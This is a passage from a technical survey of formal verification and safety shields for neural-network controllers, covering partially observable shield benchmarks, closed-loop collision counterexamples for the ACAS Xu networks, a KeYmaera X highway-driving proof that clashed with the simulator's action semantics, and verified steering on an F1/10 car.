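### Which shield is best depends on the benchmark

A user who cares about finishing the task would choose the threshold with the most safe runs. This table gives the percentage of safe runs at that threshold, again with random errors.

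| | TaxiNet | Obstacle | CartPole | Refuel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope | 53 | 31 | infeasible | infeasible |
| Forward sampling | 60 | 32.5 | 99.5 | 18.5 |
| Single belief | 63 | 42 | 98.5 | 62 |
| Observation only | 36 | 9.5 | 98.5 | 97 |
| Support-based | 0 | 0 | 98.5 | infeasible |

The observation-only shield is by far the best on Refuel but second to last on Obstacle. The support-based shield never completes a run on TaxiNet or Obstacle but is as good as most others on CartPole. Someone who tested only on CartPole would conclude that the choice of shield hardly matters.

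Scarbro and Mangal attribute most of these differences to how much a single reading reveals about the state. On CartPole, one reading almost identifies the state, so the history adds little. On Obstacle, 50 states share three readings, so a shield without memory has to block nearly every action.

CartPole's easy result also depends on how coarsely its states are divided. Each of the three bins for the pole's angle is about 10 degrees wide. A pole leaning 4 degrees to the left and one leaning 4 degrees to the right are in the same bin, though they need opposite pushes. The test runs took place in this 82-state model, so the 97 to 99 per cent of safe runs applies to the model and not to a cart that moves continuously.

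In the original version of Refuel, a trained controller was already almost perfectly safe, so a shield could improve little. Scarbro and Mangal therefore removed the readings that directly revealed whether the rover had crashed and whether it had any fuel left. This is a legitimate way to build a test of hidden danger, and they report it openly, but it means that the amount of danger in the benchmark was a design choice. The comparison also includes no controller without a shield, so the 97 per cent for the observation-only shield may be due mostly to the controller.

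Ouerdane, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality*, warn that rankings of learning methods can be artefacts of the chosen environments, and propose measuring each method against a known optimum instead. When the state is hidden, that optimum has to be the best result possible with the same readings, since a controller that knows the true state has an unfair advantage. No such figure exists for TaxiNet. Scarbro and Mangal suspect that many of Envelope's failures there are unavoidable because the images don't contain enough information, but they can't say how many.

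Envelope's lead on TaxiNet is also less certain than the first table suggests. With 200 runs, the 95 per cent interval around its 25.5 per cent failure rate is 20 to 32 per cent. That rate is the lowest from nine thresholds, and at the stricter threshold of 0.95 Envelope failed in 34 per cent of runs. In another experiment on TaxiNet, with harmful errors and ranges of various widths, Envelope's best result was failing in 27 per cent of runs and getting stuck in 19.5 per cent. The single belief failed in 29.5 per cent and got stuck in 0.5 per cent. Envelope reduces failures more clearly on Obstacle, but it gets stuck there in four runs out of five.

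The measured safety also depends on the source of the perception errors. When Scarbro and Mangal replaced errors from real images with errors from simulated ones, the highest rate of safe runs on TaxiNet fell from 53 to 22 per cent for Envelope and from 63 to 38 per cent for the single belief.

On TaxiNet, which has 16 states, Envelope takes 83 milliseconds per decision, while the single belief takes about 9 microseconds. 83 milliseconds is probably fast enough for a slow aircraft, but Envelope's calculation was impractical on Refuel, which has 344 states.

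### How far the guarantee reaches

Envelope comes with a proof. If the ranges contain the true probabilities, a run stays safe for H steps with a probability of at least

(β · γ)^H,

where γ is the lowest probability that an action stays within the safe states when the ordinary shield permits it. In all four benchmarks γ is 1. With β at 0.95 and the 20 steps of TaxiNet, the bound is 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36. In the experiment, 66 per cent of runs at this threshold ended without a failure, including those that got stuck. The bound is correct, but it would permit almost twice as many failures as occurred.

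The bound also shrinks quickly. At ten decisions per second, 20 steps last two seconds, and after half a minute the bound is about 2 in 10 million. To guarantee 99 per cent safety over just 20 steps, β would have to be 0.9995, and few actions are likely to pass that threshold when readings are as ambiguous as TaxiNet's.

Scarbro and Mangal write that "our guarantees apply to the finite models used by the shield". They say that applying them to a continuous system would first require a bound on the error introduced by the grid. This error could in principle be included in γ, but they leave that to future work. Even a small error would reduce the bound at every step. If γ were 0.99, the bound for 20 steps would fall from 0.36 to 0.29.

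The TaxiNet ranges may not meet the condition that they contain the true probabilities, because they come from the Boeing images, which mix bright and dark conditions. A confidence interval accounts for the limited number of images, but not for a change in the light. The interval for overall heading accuracy stays within one percentage point of 70 per cent, yet the accuracies in bright light and in the dark are both far outside it. The ranges for individual states are wider because each is based on fewer images, but they would also narrow around the mixed average as the data grew. A shield with separate tables for bright and dark conditions would avoid this error if it could identify which table applied.

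## ACAS Xu: properties of the networks and collisions in the closed loop

In the cases so far, researchers used grids to test or check controllers, but engineers used one to create the controller for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. They divided encounters between two aircraft into a finite number of states, solved the resulting MDP and stored the solution in a large table. Researchers later trained neural networks to imitate the table, and these networks became one of the most popular test problems in neural network verification.

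### From a grid to 45 small networks

ACAS Xu gives the drone one of five advisories every second. "Clear of conflict" means no manoeuvre is needed. The other four are weak turns to the left or right, at 1.5 degrees per second, and strong turns to the left or right, at 3 degrees per second.

*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes how the table works. Seven variables define an encounter: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its relative heading, the two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, and the previous advisory. An algorithm scores every advisory in every discretized state in advance, balancing the risk of a collision against disruptive alerts. In flight, the system rounds the situation to the nearest grid point and picks the advisory with the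 best score. To allow for sensor error, it averages the scores over the possible true states, weighted by their probability.

The full table takes up hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers removed states where neighbouring scores were similar, but the remaining 120 million states needed over 2 gigabytes. Older certified aircraft computers can't hold that much, and certifying new hardware is slow and expensive. Julian and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to reproduce the scores, which takes up 2.4 megabytes.

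A single large network took 50 times as long as the table to compute an advisory. Forty-five small networks replaced it, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until loss of vertical separation. Only one of them has to run at a time, so they were slightly faster than the table.

The first array of networks was less safe than the lookup table. In simulated encounters with sensor noise, its probability of a near mid-air collision was 1.85 in 10,000, compared with 1.47 for the table. After two changes to the training, the networks' probability fell to 1.45 in 10,000. Over 10 million encounters, that is about 20 fewer near collisions than with the table, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Julian and colleagues suggest proving properties of the networks as a further check.

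### A turn that comes too late

The 45 networks in the standard benchmark have six layers of 50 units each. Researchers check them against ten properties. The third, which is typical, requires the network to command a turn if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the drone. A verifier considers every input within given ranges of distance, angle and speed. It either proves that "clear of conflict", the advisory not to turn, never gets the best score or returns an input for which it does.

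This is an open-loop property, and satisfying it does not show that the drone avoids a collision. Suppose that the drone and an intruder fly straight at each other at 1,000 feet per second each and are 4,000 feet apart. The network commands a strong turn, as the property requires. Two seconds later the aircraft meet. By then the drone has turned 6 degrees and moved about 105 feet sideways, while a near mid-air collision means coming within 500 feet at the same altitude. To get far enough away, it would have had to start turning when the aircraft were still almost 9,000 feet apart. (These figures are original calculations.)

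An earlier turn doesn't guarantee safety either, because the network issues a new advisory every second and may later reverse the turn. The property also covers only intruders directly ahead, so it doesn't apply when a faster aircraft approaches from behind.

### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to prove closed-loop safety for the system's whole operating range. That range includes drone speeds of 100 to 1,200 feet per second and intruder speeds of up to 1,200 feet per second. An encounter begins with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (about 18.5 kilometres) apart, beyond the networks' range.

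Their assumptions favour the system. The sensors are perfect, the drone follows each advisory immediately and exactly, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies in a straight line.

They simplified the controller by quantizing the state, or rounding the positions, speeds and heading before passing them to the network. The network then receives only finitely many inputs, so a computer can run it on each one. The aircraft still move continuously.

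Tracking every possible encounter forwards would be wasteful, since few end in a collision. Bak and Tran start from the collisions instead:

1. They divide all collision states into small sets by position, speed and heading, and consider each possible last advisory separately.
2. For each set, they compute exactly where the aircraft must have been one second earlier if the drone was following that advisory.
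3. They run the networks on the rounded versions of these earlier states and keep only the states in which the controller would really have issued the advisory.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 from the remaining states.

If the search runs out of earlier states for every set, no encounter in the quantized system ends in a collision. If it reaches a state beyond the networks' range, it has found a path from a normal start to a collision.

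That path may exist only because of the rounding. Bak and Tran therefore simulate the original system, with unrounded inputs, from the same starting state. If the aircraft miss each other there, they halve one of the rounding steps and search again. They prove that this process ends either with a safety proof for the quantized system or with a real counterexample in the original one.

Rounding positions to 500 feet, speeds to 100 feet per second and headings to 1.5 degrees gave 1,267,200 sets to check. The search usually found a counterexample within a minute, and the first counterexamples also led to collisions in the original system.

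### Four collisions

Bak and Tran describe four counterexamples in the original, unquantized system in detail. Speeds are in feet per second.

| Drone's speed | Intruder's speed | Intruder's starting direction | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1,113 | Ahead, to the left | The drone turned as soon as the intruder was in range, but they came within 309 feet |
| 114 | 1,100 | Behind, slightly to the left | The drone turned back into the intruder's path |
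| 964 | 1,198 | Ahead, to the left | The drone kept turning right until the aircraft were just under 500 feet apart |
| 111 | 390 | Ahead, to the right | The advisory switched from weak left to strong right shortly before the collision |

Bak and Tran think a longer range might prevent the collision in the first row, because the networks could then command a turn earlier. An advisory not to turn might also prevent it.

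They find the case in the second row particularly concerning, because the drone was already moving out of the intruder's way. If it had flown straight on, the aircraft would have passed about 4,250 feet apart (an original calculation from the starting positions and speeds). The networks commanded a right turn, and after 61 seconds the distance was 254 feet. A system can therefore reduce the total number of collisions and still cause new ones. The usual safety measure, which compares the number of near collisions with and without the system, does not reveal these new collisions.

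In the last row, the probable cause is how the networks represent angles. An intruder directly behind the drone can be at either +180 or −180 degrees. The advisory changed just as the angle jumped from one value to the other, although the aircraft had hardly moved relative to each other. This case may matter most in practice because the aircraft fly at ordinary speeds, about 120 and 430 kilometres per hour, while the intruders in the other rows fly near or above the speed of sound.

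Random simulation rarely finds such cases. Bak and Tran ran 150 million encounters at the same altitude, with starting states spread evenly over the operating range, and found about 17 collisions per 1.5 million. The fastest drone to collide in these runs flew at 452 feet per second, while the backward search found a collision at 882. When the aircraft had a relative vertical speed, 150 million runs produced about seven collisions.

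The rate of about one collision in 88,000 encounters assumes ideal conditions and evenly spread starting states, so it does not estimate the risk in real airspace, where slow drones seldom meet aircraft flying at the speed of sound. A counterexample proves that the controller can cause a collision or fail to prevent one, but it does not show how often this would happen.

### The case that was proved safe

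Because many of the collisions involved a slow drone and a fast intruder, Bak and Tran restricted the drone's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. They rounded positions to 250 feet and speeds to 50 feet per second. With these settings, their search checked 3.7 million sets in about 32 minutes and proved the quantized system safe. For speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second the proof failed, and with finer rounding they found the counterexample in the third row of the table.

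The proof and the counterexamples both make the favourable assumptions that the intruder flies straight and the sensors are accurate. A more realistic model would let the intruder turn and the sensors err, but it would still include cases where neither happens, so the collisions would remain possible. The safety proof would not carry over, because it does not cover an intruder that turns towards the drone.

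The proof also applies only to the quantized controller. On the bouncing ball, a sound grid included all the behaviour of the continuous system, but here the original network receives slightly different inputs than the quantized one does and may choose a different advisory. Bak and Tran point out that proving the quantized system safe doesn't prove the original one safe.

A practical way around this is to build the rounding into the drone's software, so that the verified controller is the one that flies. Bak and Tran suggest that this could be attractive for certification, although it would usually make performance slightly worse. The controller would then behave like a large lookup table again, but the networks would still need far less storage than an actual table. The other assumptions, such as the intruder flying straight, would remain because the drone's software can't enforce them.

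### Between two checks

Bak and Tran check for a collision only once a second. The danger zone around an aircraft is a circle 1,000 feet across. If two aircraft approach head-on at 1,200 feet per second each, their closing speed is 2,400 feet per second, and one crosses the other's zone in

1,000 / 2,400 ≈ 0.42 seconds.

The two aircraft can therefore be more than 500 feet apart at one check, pass through each other's position, and be more than 500 feet apart again at the next. If the checks fall at random moments, this happens in 58 per cent of such encounters.

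The proof establishes that the aircraft are never too close at whole seconds, so it doesn't rule out a collision between those times. This gap is widest in the restricted case, where the drone flies at 1,000 feet per second or more, because crossing the zone in a head-on encounter at those speeds takes at most a second.

A counterexample remains valid whatever happens between checks, because aircraft that are 254 feet apart at a check are too close at that moment. More frequent checks could only add collisions to the list.

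The 58 per cent figure overstates the gap, because the proof covers every starting distance beyond the networks' range. If both aircraft fly straight and collide between two checks, the proof also covers the same encounter with a slightly later start, for which a check does fall inside the zone. But if the drone turns, a different start also changes when it receives its advisories. Starting a weak turn half a second later leaves the heading off by 0.75 degrees, and after 50 seconds at 1,000 feet per second the drone is about 650 feet from where it would have been. This is a different encounter, so proving it safe doesn't show that the original is safe.

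Bak and Tran mention a remedy from hybrid systems analysis, which is to enlarge the starting set before the step-by-step calculation so that it accounts for all motion between steps. In a backward search, the starting set is the set of collisions, so it would have to include every state from which the aircraft come too close before the next check. At the highest closing speed, the aircraft in such a state may still be 2,900 feet apart. The search would then have more states to rule out, and the proof for fast drones might no longer succeed.

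### An early prototype and the real table

Bak and Tran found the collisions in a neural compression of an early prototype. ACAS Xu itself uses tables. It flew on NASA's Ikhana drone in a successful test in 2014, and *Analyzing the Closed-Loop Performance of Detect-And-Avoid Systems* (2023) cites a published performance standard for it, DO-386. Bak and Tran did not test the table on the encounters in which the networks failed. Some of the collisions may be due to compression errors, while others, such as the one at the edge of the range, may also occur with the table.

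*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compared five of the benchmark networks with current tables. The networks agreed with the tables in 92 to 99 per cent of the states marked clear of conflict, but in only 57 to 70 per cent of those that required a turn. Since most states need no turn, an average over all states would hide much of this disagreement.

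The networks may not be the cause of all of this. The tables that Boniol and colleagues used contain about 450 million states in total, almost four times as many as the table that Julian and colleagues compressed in 2018, so the networks were probably trained on a different version.

Boniol and colleagues also checked the ten benchmark properties on the tables. The third, about an intruder directly ahead, holds on all five tables, but four of the others fail on at least one. They ask whether the tables or the properties should count as the correct specification. A network that satisfied these four properties everywhere would have to disagree with the current tables somewhere, so proving a property does not prove that the network compresses the tables faithfully.

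The original reason for using neural networks has also weakened. Boniol and colleagues store the tables as binary decision diagrams, which save space by storing repeated patterns only once. The five diagrams take about 12 megabytes instead of 4.7 gigabytes and give the same advisory as the tables in every state. However, they don't contain the scores, which the system needs to choose an advisory when there are several intruders.

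An alternative is to keep the networks and add a "safety net", a stored part of the table for regions where the networks are unreliable. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) studies this on HCAS and VCAS, two open-source prototypes for horizontal and vertical collision avoidance. Safety nets and decision diagrams both address how faithfully the software reproduces the table. Determining whether the table's advisories keep two moving aircraft apart still requires analyzing the closed loop.

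### Other closed-loop analyses

In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) used a forward method on the simpler HorizontalCAS networks. They computed regions that contain every state the aircraft could reach and checked whether any included a near collision. This method can allow for sensor error, inexact turns and a pilot's delayed response, which Bak and Tran exclude.

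According to Bak and Tran, however, the analysis took 227 processor hours even with both speeds fixed, at 200 and 185 feet per second. At the same speeds, their method proved the larger quantized ACAS Xu system safe in about a minute on a machine with 128 virtual processors, or roughly two processor hours. The two results are not equivalent, because their proof assumes perfect sensing and rounds the networks' inputs.

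Clavière, Asselin and colleagues analysed the ACAS Xu networks themselves in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020), aiming to prove that no unsafe state is reachable within a fixed time. Bak and Tran note that such forward analyses had succeeded only for specific scenarios with small sets of starting states. These methods also can't easily produce counterexamples, because the computed regions include states that no aircraft would reach.

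*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) removes the time limit. The researchers start from an earlier proof of which manoeuvres keep two aircraft apart indefinitely under given equations of motion, then check whether the network always chooses one of them. On networks for vertical collision avoidance, they prove some scenarios safe and map the regions with counterexamples in others.

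The second step is an open-loop check, like the one for an intruder directly ahead, but its property comes from a proof about the aircraft's motion rather than an intuition about sensible behaviour. Passing the check therefore implies closed-loop safety, provided that the equations of motion and the assumptions about the intruder hold.

### The networks as a test for tools

The ACAS Xu networks remain useful for the more modest purpose of comparing verification tools. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), describes the benchmark, in which tools check the first four properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 problems. When researchers first attempted these problems, some took days and others never finished. In 2025, the time limit was 116 seconds per problem.

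The competition used the networks again in 2026, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The tool α,β-CROWN won overall in both years. Vibecheck, a tool written largely by AI, from a team that includes Bak, came second in 2026. Marzari and colleagues classify three of the four best tools of 2026 as methods for single decisions.

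Even these proofs are only as reliable as the software that produces them. Eight of the 13 tools in 2026 gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample in the main track. The winner did so once and another leading tool 94 times. Some errors come from rounding, which can make a result very close to the limit depend on the order of the arithmetic. Bak and Tran's search is less exposed to such errors because it only runs the networks and doesn't reason about their internal structure.

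The ACAS Xu networks also have only about 13,000 parameters each, while the largest network in the competition has 138 million. Fast results on the ACAS Xu networks are evidence of progress on small networks with few inputs, but not on systems that steer by camera.

The competition has begun to include closed-loop questions that the same tools can handle. Kaulen and colleagues describe a benchmark called cersyve, which covers nine control tasks with two to six state variables. Its designers combine the controller, the equations of motion and a learned description of the safe states into a single network. The tool then has to prove that a system starting in a safe state always stays in one.

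## Highway-env: a proof about a specification the simulator did not follow

The safety proof for fast ACAS Xu drones applied to a controller with rounded inputs and checked for collisions once a second. A proof can also reason about continuous motion, without rounding or gaps between checks. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) attempted this for neural networks that drive a car on a highway. KeYmaera X is a theorem prover, a program that helps construct a mathematical proof and checks every step.

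The problem came from a challenge at ABZ 2025, a conference on formal methods. Its designers supplied a written specification, a configuration of the open-source driving simulator highway-env, and trained neural networks. Prebet and colleagues worked on the single-lane version, in which the car can only brake, idle or accelerate. They proved that a car that follows certain rules never crashes, however long the trip lasts. But the proof applies to the car in the written specification, and the simulated car behaved differently.

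### From stopping distances to a proof

The model contains two cars in one lane, whose positions and speeds change continuously according to equations of motion. The controlled car picks a new acceleration at discrete moments at most T seconds apart, while the other car can change its acceleration at any moment. The proof covers everything the other car could do within its physical limits, so it doesn't require an estimate of how often that car brakes.

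The next step is to work out when an action is safe. Suppose that the controlled car is behind, at position x and speed v, and the front car is at position y and speed w. Both are L metres long. The controlled car can rely on a deceleration of at least b, while the front car may brake as hard as B. If the cars are not already touching, the controlled car can safely accelerate at a until its next decision if

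x + vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2b) + L < y + w²/(2B).

The left side is the point where the car would stop if it accelerated for T seconds and only then braked, plus one car length. The right side is the point where the front car would stop if it braked as hard as possible immediately. (Hard braking, and a car that stops within T seconds, have their own versions of the condition.)

For example, suppose both cars are 5 m long, drive at 30 m/s and brake at 5 m/s², with one decision per second. Idling is safe if their positions are more than 35 m apart, and accelerating at 5 m/s² is safe only beyond 70 m. Braking is safe at any distance over 5 m, since both cars stop in the same distance.

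The proof then works by induction. If the car starts in a state where braking would still prevent a crash, every safe action leaves it in such a state at the next decision. The same holds for all later decisions, so the car never crashes. The proof has no time limit, unlike Bacci and Parker's bound for the bouncing ball, which covered 20 decisions. It also covers the motion between decisions and holds for any values of T, L, b and B within the model's basic constraints.

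This proves that the rules are safe, but a neural network may break them. The network returns three numbers, and the largest determines the action. A second tool, NCubeV, covers every state in which braking would still prevent a crash and searches for any where the network picks an unsafe action. If there are none, the network is safe in the model. As with the networks for vertical collision avoidance, checking single decisions then gives a closed-loop guarantee.

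For this to work, each action needs a physical meaning. In the proof, "brake" means decelerating by at least b, and "idle" means keeping a constant speed.

### When "brake" means accelerate

The written specification defines the actions in the same way, so braking always slows a moving car. Prebet and colleagues examined the supplied networks by hand and found that the simulator used different actions under similar names. Each action changed a reference speed, and a low-level controller then moved the car's actual speed towards it.

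In the paper's example, a car drives at 10 m/s with a reference speed of 20 m/s. "Brake" lowers the reference speed to 15 m/s, which is still above the car's speed, so the car accelerates. "Faster" can likewise slow the car down if the reference speed remains below its current speed.

Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.vehicle.controller* contains the formula for the low-level controller. The acceleration is the difference between the reference and the actual speed, divided by 0.6 seconds. In the example, the car would therefore reach about 14 m/s within a second and travel about 12.5 m. A car that braked at 5 m/s² would have stopped after 10 m. (These distances are original calculations.)

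The effect also depends on the version and settings. In the simulator's 2026 code, "slower" selects the reference speed one step below the car's current speed. With the study's reference speeds of 0, 5, 10 and so on up to 40 m/s, a car at 10 m/s would brake. With the code's default reference speeds of 20, 25 and 30 m/s, "slower" makes the same car accelerate towards 20 m/s, and no sequence of commands can stop it.

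"Idle" is ambiguous too, because the car keeps moving towards whatever reference an earlier action set. The networks receive positions and speeds but not the reference, so it is hidden state even if the sensors are perfect. The same action can therefore have different effects in two situations that give a network identical inputs.

The simulator's documentation, Farama Foundation's *Actions*, explains that these "meta-actions" set targets for low-level controllers. The mistake was to combine them with a specification that assumed direct control of the acceleration. In Racetrack this mismatch can't arise, because the rules define how acceleration changes the velocity. Anyone who verifies a controller for a more realistic system has to check what happens between the network's output and the wheels.

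One remedy would be to add the reference speed and the low-level controller to the model. But "brake" would then no longer guarantee a deceleration of b, so the safety condition would have to change too. Prebet and colleagues instead switched the simulator to a setting where the network controls the acceleration directly, and trained new networks. Their verification results apply to these new networks, not the ones that came with the challenge.

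The new setting is also easy to misuse. It takes a minimum and a maximum acceleration, and if a user enters a list of accelerations, it interpolates between the first two without warning. Someone who entered −5, 0 and 5 would get −5, −2.5 and 0, so the car couldn't accelerate.

### Good test results, thousands of unsafe regions

The first new network had no crashes in 1,000 simulated drives, but it failed verification. NCubeV found 14,917 regions of states in which the network made an unsafe decision. Prebet and colleagues then trained a second network, which also failed verification.

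To find out whether these decisions led to crashes, they started simulations from a representative state in each region, using two configurations that differ in how the front car behaves. In the default configuration, it follows the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that researchers developed to study traffic jams. In the braking configuration, it makes an emergency stop. "Default" refers to the traffic, not to the simulator's default actions, since both networks controlled the acceleration directly.

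| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the two hidden layers | 256 units each | 16 units each |
| Cars in the verified scenario | 2 | 2 to 5 |
| Verification time | 3.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| Regions with unsafe decisions | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Crashes found, default | 538 | 4,852 |
| Crashes found, braking | 3,593 | 8,713 |

The crash counts show that many of the network's unsafe decisions lead to crashes in the simulator. Braking could have prevented all 538 of the first network's crashes in default traffic. The counts can't be read as crash rates, because Prebet and colleagues don't report how many simulations they ran to find the crashes, and the simulations began in states where the network was already known to make a mistake. The counts also don't show that the second network is worse than the first, because the two verifications covered different numbers of cars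 and made different assumptions about the brakes.

The first network had little chance to learn this in training, because cars that follow the Intelligent Driver Model rarely brake hard and its own car's brakes always worked at full strength. In another 1,000 simulations, the front car made an emergency stop and the network's car could brake only at the minimum guaranteed strength. Prebet and colleagues report that the network, which had never crashed in default traffic, crashed in 99.6 per cent of these runs.

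The training was changed for the second network so that, at each decision, a surrounding car had a 15 per cent chance of starting an emergency stop, and most runs began in states where a crash was still avoidable. The resulting network had no crashes in 1,000 runs behind a braking car. This puts the crash probability below about 0.3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, but only for starting states drawn in the same way. NCubeV searched the whole range of states that the specification allowed and still found over 11,000 unsafe regions.

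Better training might still produce a safe network. The second network was tiny, to make verification easier, and Prebet and colleagues kept the version saved after only 22,000 training steps.

Some of the second network's crashes seemed to contradict the proof. In 181 default cases and 40 braking cases, the car crashed even when it made an emergency stop instead of following the network. The cause was the simulator's arithmetic, which advances the cars in short time steps using Euler's method. In its simplest form, this method treats the speed as constant during each step, so a braking car travels slightly too far. At ten steps per second, a car that brakes from 30 m/s at 5 m/s² travels 1.5 m too far before stopping, compared with 0.15 m at a hundred steps per second (an original calculation).

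With finer steps, these crashes disappeared, but almost all the crashes under the network's control remained. The approximation here produced collisions that the equations rule out, whereas rounding in Racetrack could hide a collision with the corner of a wall. A disagreement between a proof and a simulator therefore doesn't show which of them is wrong.

### What the proof was good for

Neither network passed, but the safety condition can also serve as a shield. Prebet and colleagues tested two versions on the first network. One replaces any unsafe action with braking, and the other picks the safe action that the network rates highest. Neither version had a crash in 1,000 runs per configuration, even when the car ahead braked.

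| Average reward | Default | Braking |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 17.63 | 5.44 |
| Unsafe actions replaced with braking | 16.72 | 16.47 |
| Highest-rated safe action | 17.63 | 16.47 |

The shield that picks the highest-rated safe action did not reduce performance in default traffic, and it prevented the crashes behind a braking car. This is probably the study's most useful practical result, because the shield works without retraining the network and engineers can use their own car's values.

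But the test conditions matched the proof closely. The runs started in states where braking would still prevent a crash, and the "brake" action did slow the car. With the original actions, a shield that braked in response to danger could have sped the car up. Prebet and colleagues also had to relax the shield's check that the traffic still fits the model, because the simulator differed so much from the model that the full check would have turned the shield off in most states.

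The proof also helped expose the mismatch, because connecting it to the networks required a precise physical definition of each action, which counting crashes does not require. The theorem prover itself did not detect the mismatch. Prebet and colleagues conclude that highway-env in its current form "provides no reliable basis" for training safe networks. That is fair for the default traffic, in which a network can perform perfectly without learning to handle an emergency stop. They acknowledge that when a model and a simulator disagree, the model may be the one that is wrong. Here the written specification showed that the simulator was wrong, but many projects don't have one.

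The specification is still an idealization. The controlled car knows the exact position and speed of the car ahead, and the full check with up to five cars assumes that the cars further ahead don't force the front car to brake. Nobody compared the equations with a physical car.

### Other teams on the same highway

Other researchers added shields to the simulator in different ways. The most detailed results are in *Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time*, by Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues. They used the original networks, and their shield orders the car to go "slower" whenever it is less than a safe distance from the car ahead. The formula for this distance also compares stopping points, but always assumes that the controlled car accelerates fully before it reacts.

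The networks crashed 210 times in 400 runs without the shield and once in 800 runs with it. However, 200 of the 210 crashes involved networks that the challenge's designers had deliberately trained to crash. The ordinary networks never crashed in the single-lane runs, so the shield had no crashes to prevent there. On three lanes, they crashed in 10 of 100 runs without the shield and in none of 100 with it.

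With the ordinary single-lane network and one decision per second, the most cautious version of the shield cut the distance the car covered in 100 seconds to 80 m, from 970 m without a shield. With another version, which also sped the car up when the road was clear, the car covered 1,440 m without a crash.

The one crash with a shield happened on a three-lane road. The simulator reports only the four closest cars ahead, and cars in other lanes took up these places, so the car directly ahead became visible too late. Bombarda and colleagues had no crashes when the controller made two decisions per second instead of one. They also note that the safe distance can exceed the simulator's viewing range of 200 m. The KeYmaera X proof excludes both visibility problems by assuming that the front car's position is always available to the controlled car.

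A third team's shield checks the network's preferred actions in turn until it finds a safe one. In fomaad's *Enhancing Decision-making Safety in AD Through Online Model Checking*, an action is safe if the time to collision, at the cars' current speeds, stays at or above two seconds until the next check. According to the project page, the shield effectively prevented collisions in the simulator, with only small losses in efficiency.

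This criterion is weaker than the one based on stopping distances. Suppose two cars drive at 30 m/s with a gap of 20 m between them, and the front car starts to brake at 5 m/s². A second later the gap is 17.5 m and the time to collision is 3.5 seconds, so the criterion is still met. But even if the rear car now brakes equally hard, it will hit the front car, because it needs 90 m to stop and has only 80 m. (This is an original calculation.) If front cars in the simulator rarely brake hard, tests in default traffic are unlikely to reveal the difference.

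In *On The Road Again (Safely)*, Betancourt and Castiglioni (2025) replaced the neural network with a controller written for Stark, a tool for analysing systems under uncertainty. They used statistical model checking to study how well the controller stays safe under disturbances.

Bombarda and colleagues also formally verified their shield, proving that whenever the distance is too short, its next output is "SLOWER". This raises the problem of action names again, because the proof doesn't cover whether the car slows down in time. The evidence for that comes from the 800 simulated runs.

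## F1/10: verified controllers on a real car

The highway proof was confined to a simulator. In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) tested similar proofs on a physical car. At the University of Pennsylvania, they trained twelve neural networks to steer a small racing car, tried to prove each one safe in a model, and then ran all twelve on the car in a real hallway. Because the twelve included networks they had failed to verify, the results can be used to check whether a proof predicted safe driving.

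The F1/10 is a one-tenth-scale racing car that teams enter in a self-driving competition. It can reach 40 miles per hour (about 18 m/s), but in this study it ran at constant throttle, with a top speed of about 2.4 m/s. The network controlled only the steering.

### The model of the car and its sensor

The model has four variables: the position (x, y), the speed v and the heading θ. It is a bicycle model, which treats each pair of wheels as a single wheel. With the constants that Ivanov and colleagues fitted to their car, it simplifies to

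dx/dt = v · cos θ, dy/dt = v · sin θ, dθ/dt = v · tan δ / 0.45, dv/dt = 1.633 · (2.4 − v),

where δ is the steering angle, at most 15 degrees to either side, and 0.45 m is the distance between the axles. The model ignores sideways slip, because most verification tools can't process the formula for it. At low speed this made no significant difference to the model's predictions.

The car's only sensor is a LiDAR, which sends out laser rays and measures the distance to the first obstacle along each one. A full scan has 1,081 rays, a quarter of a degree apart, with a range of 5 m. The network receives only distances, so it has to steer without measurements of the car's position, heading or speed.

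The model calculates these distances from the geometry of the hallway. If a wall is d metres away, a ray that leaves the car at an angle φ from the shortest line to the wall has length d / cos φ. The TaxiNet models represented perception errors as probabilities, but this model includes no sensor errors.

Even a perfect sensor is hard to analyse, because a small uncertainty about the car's heading becomes a large uncertainty about the network's input. If the wall is 0.75 m away, turning the car by one degree changes the reading of a ray that points almost straight at the wall by about a tenth of a millimetre. For a ray at 80 degrees, the same turn changes the reading from 4.32 to 4.79 m (an original calculation).

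### Forty rays out of 1,081

The property to prove was that the car stays at least 0.3 m from the walls during 7 seconds of driving, including a right-angled turn. The car may start anywhere in a 20 cm wide strip in the middle of the hallway. In the model, it covers about 15 m and makes 70 steering decisions in this time.

Ivanov and colleagues used Verisig, a tool that rewrites the neural network as a hybrid system and joins it to the equations for the car and the sensor. A second tool, Flow*, then computes regions that contain every state the car could reach. To keep these regions small, the researchers cut the starting strip into slices 0.5 cm wide and verified each one. If that failed, they tried slices of 0.2 cm and then 0.1 cm.

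Most of the difficulty came from the sensor. When the car's position is slightly uncertain, a ray near a corner might hit either of two walls, so the tool has to follow both possibilities. The number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of rays. The neural network took only about a tenth of the computing time.

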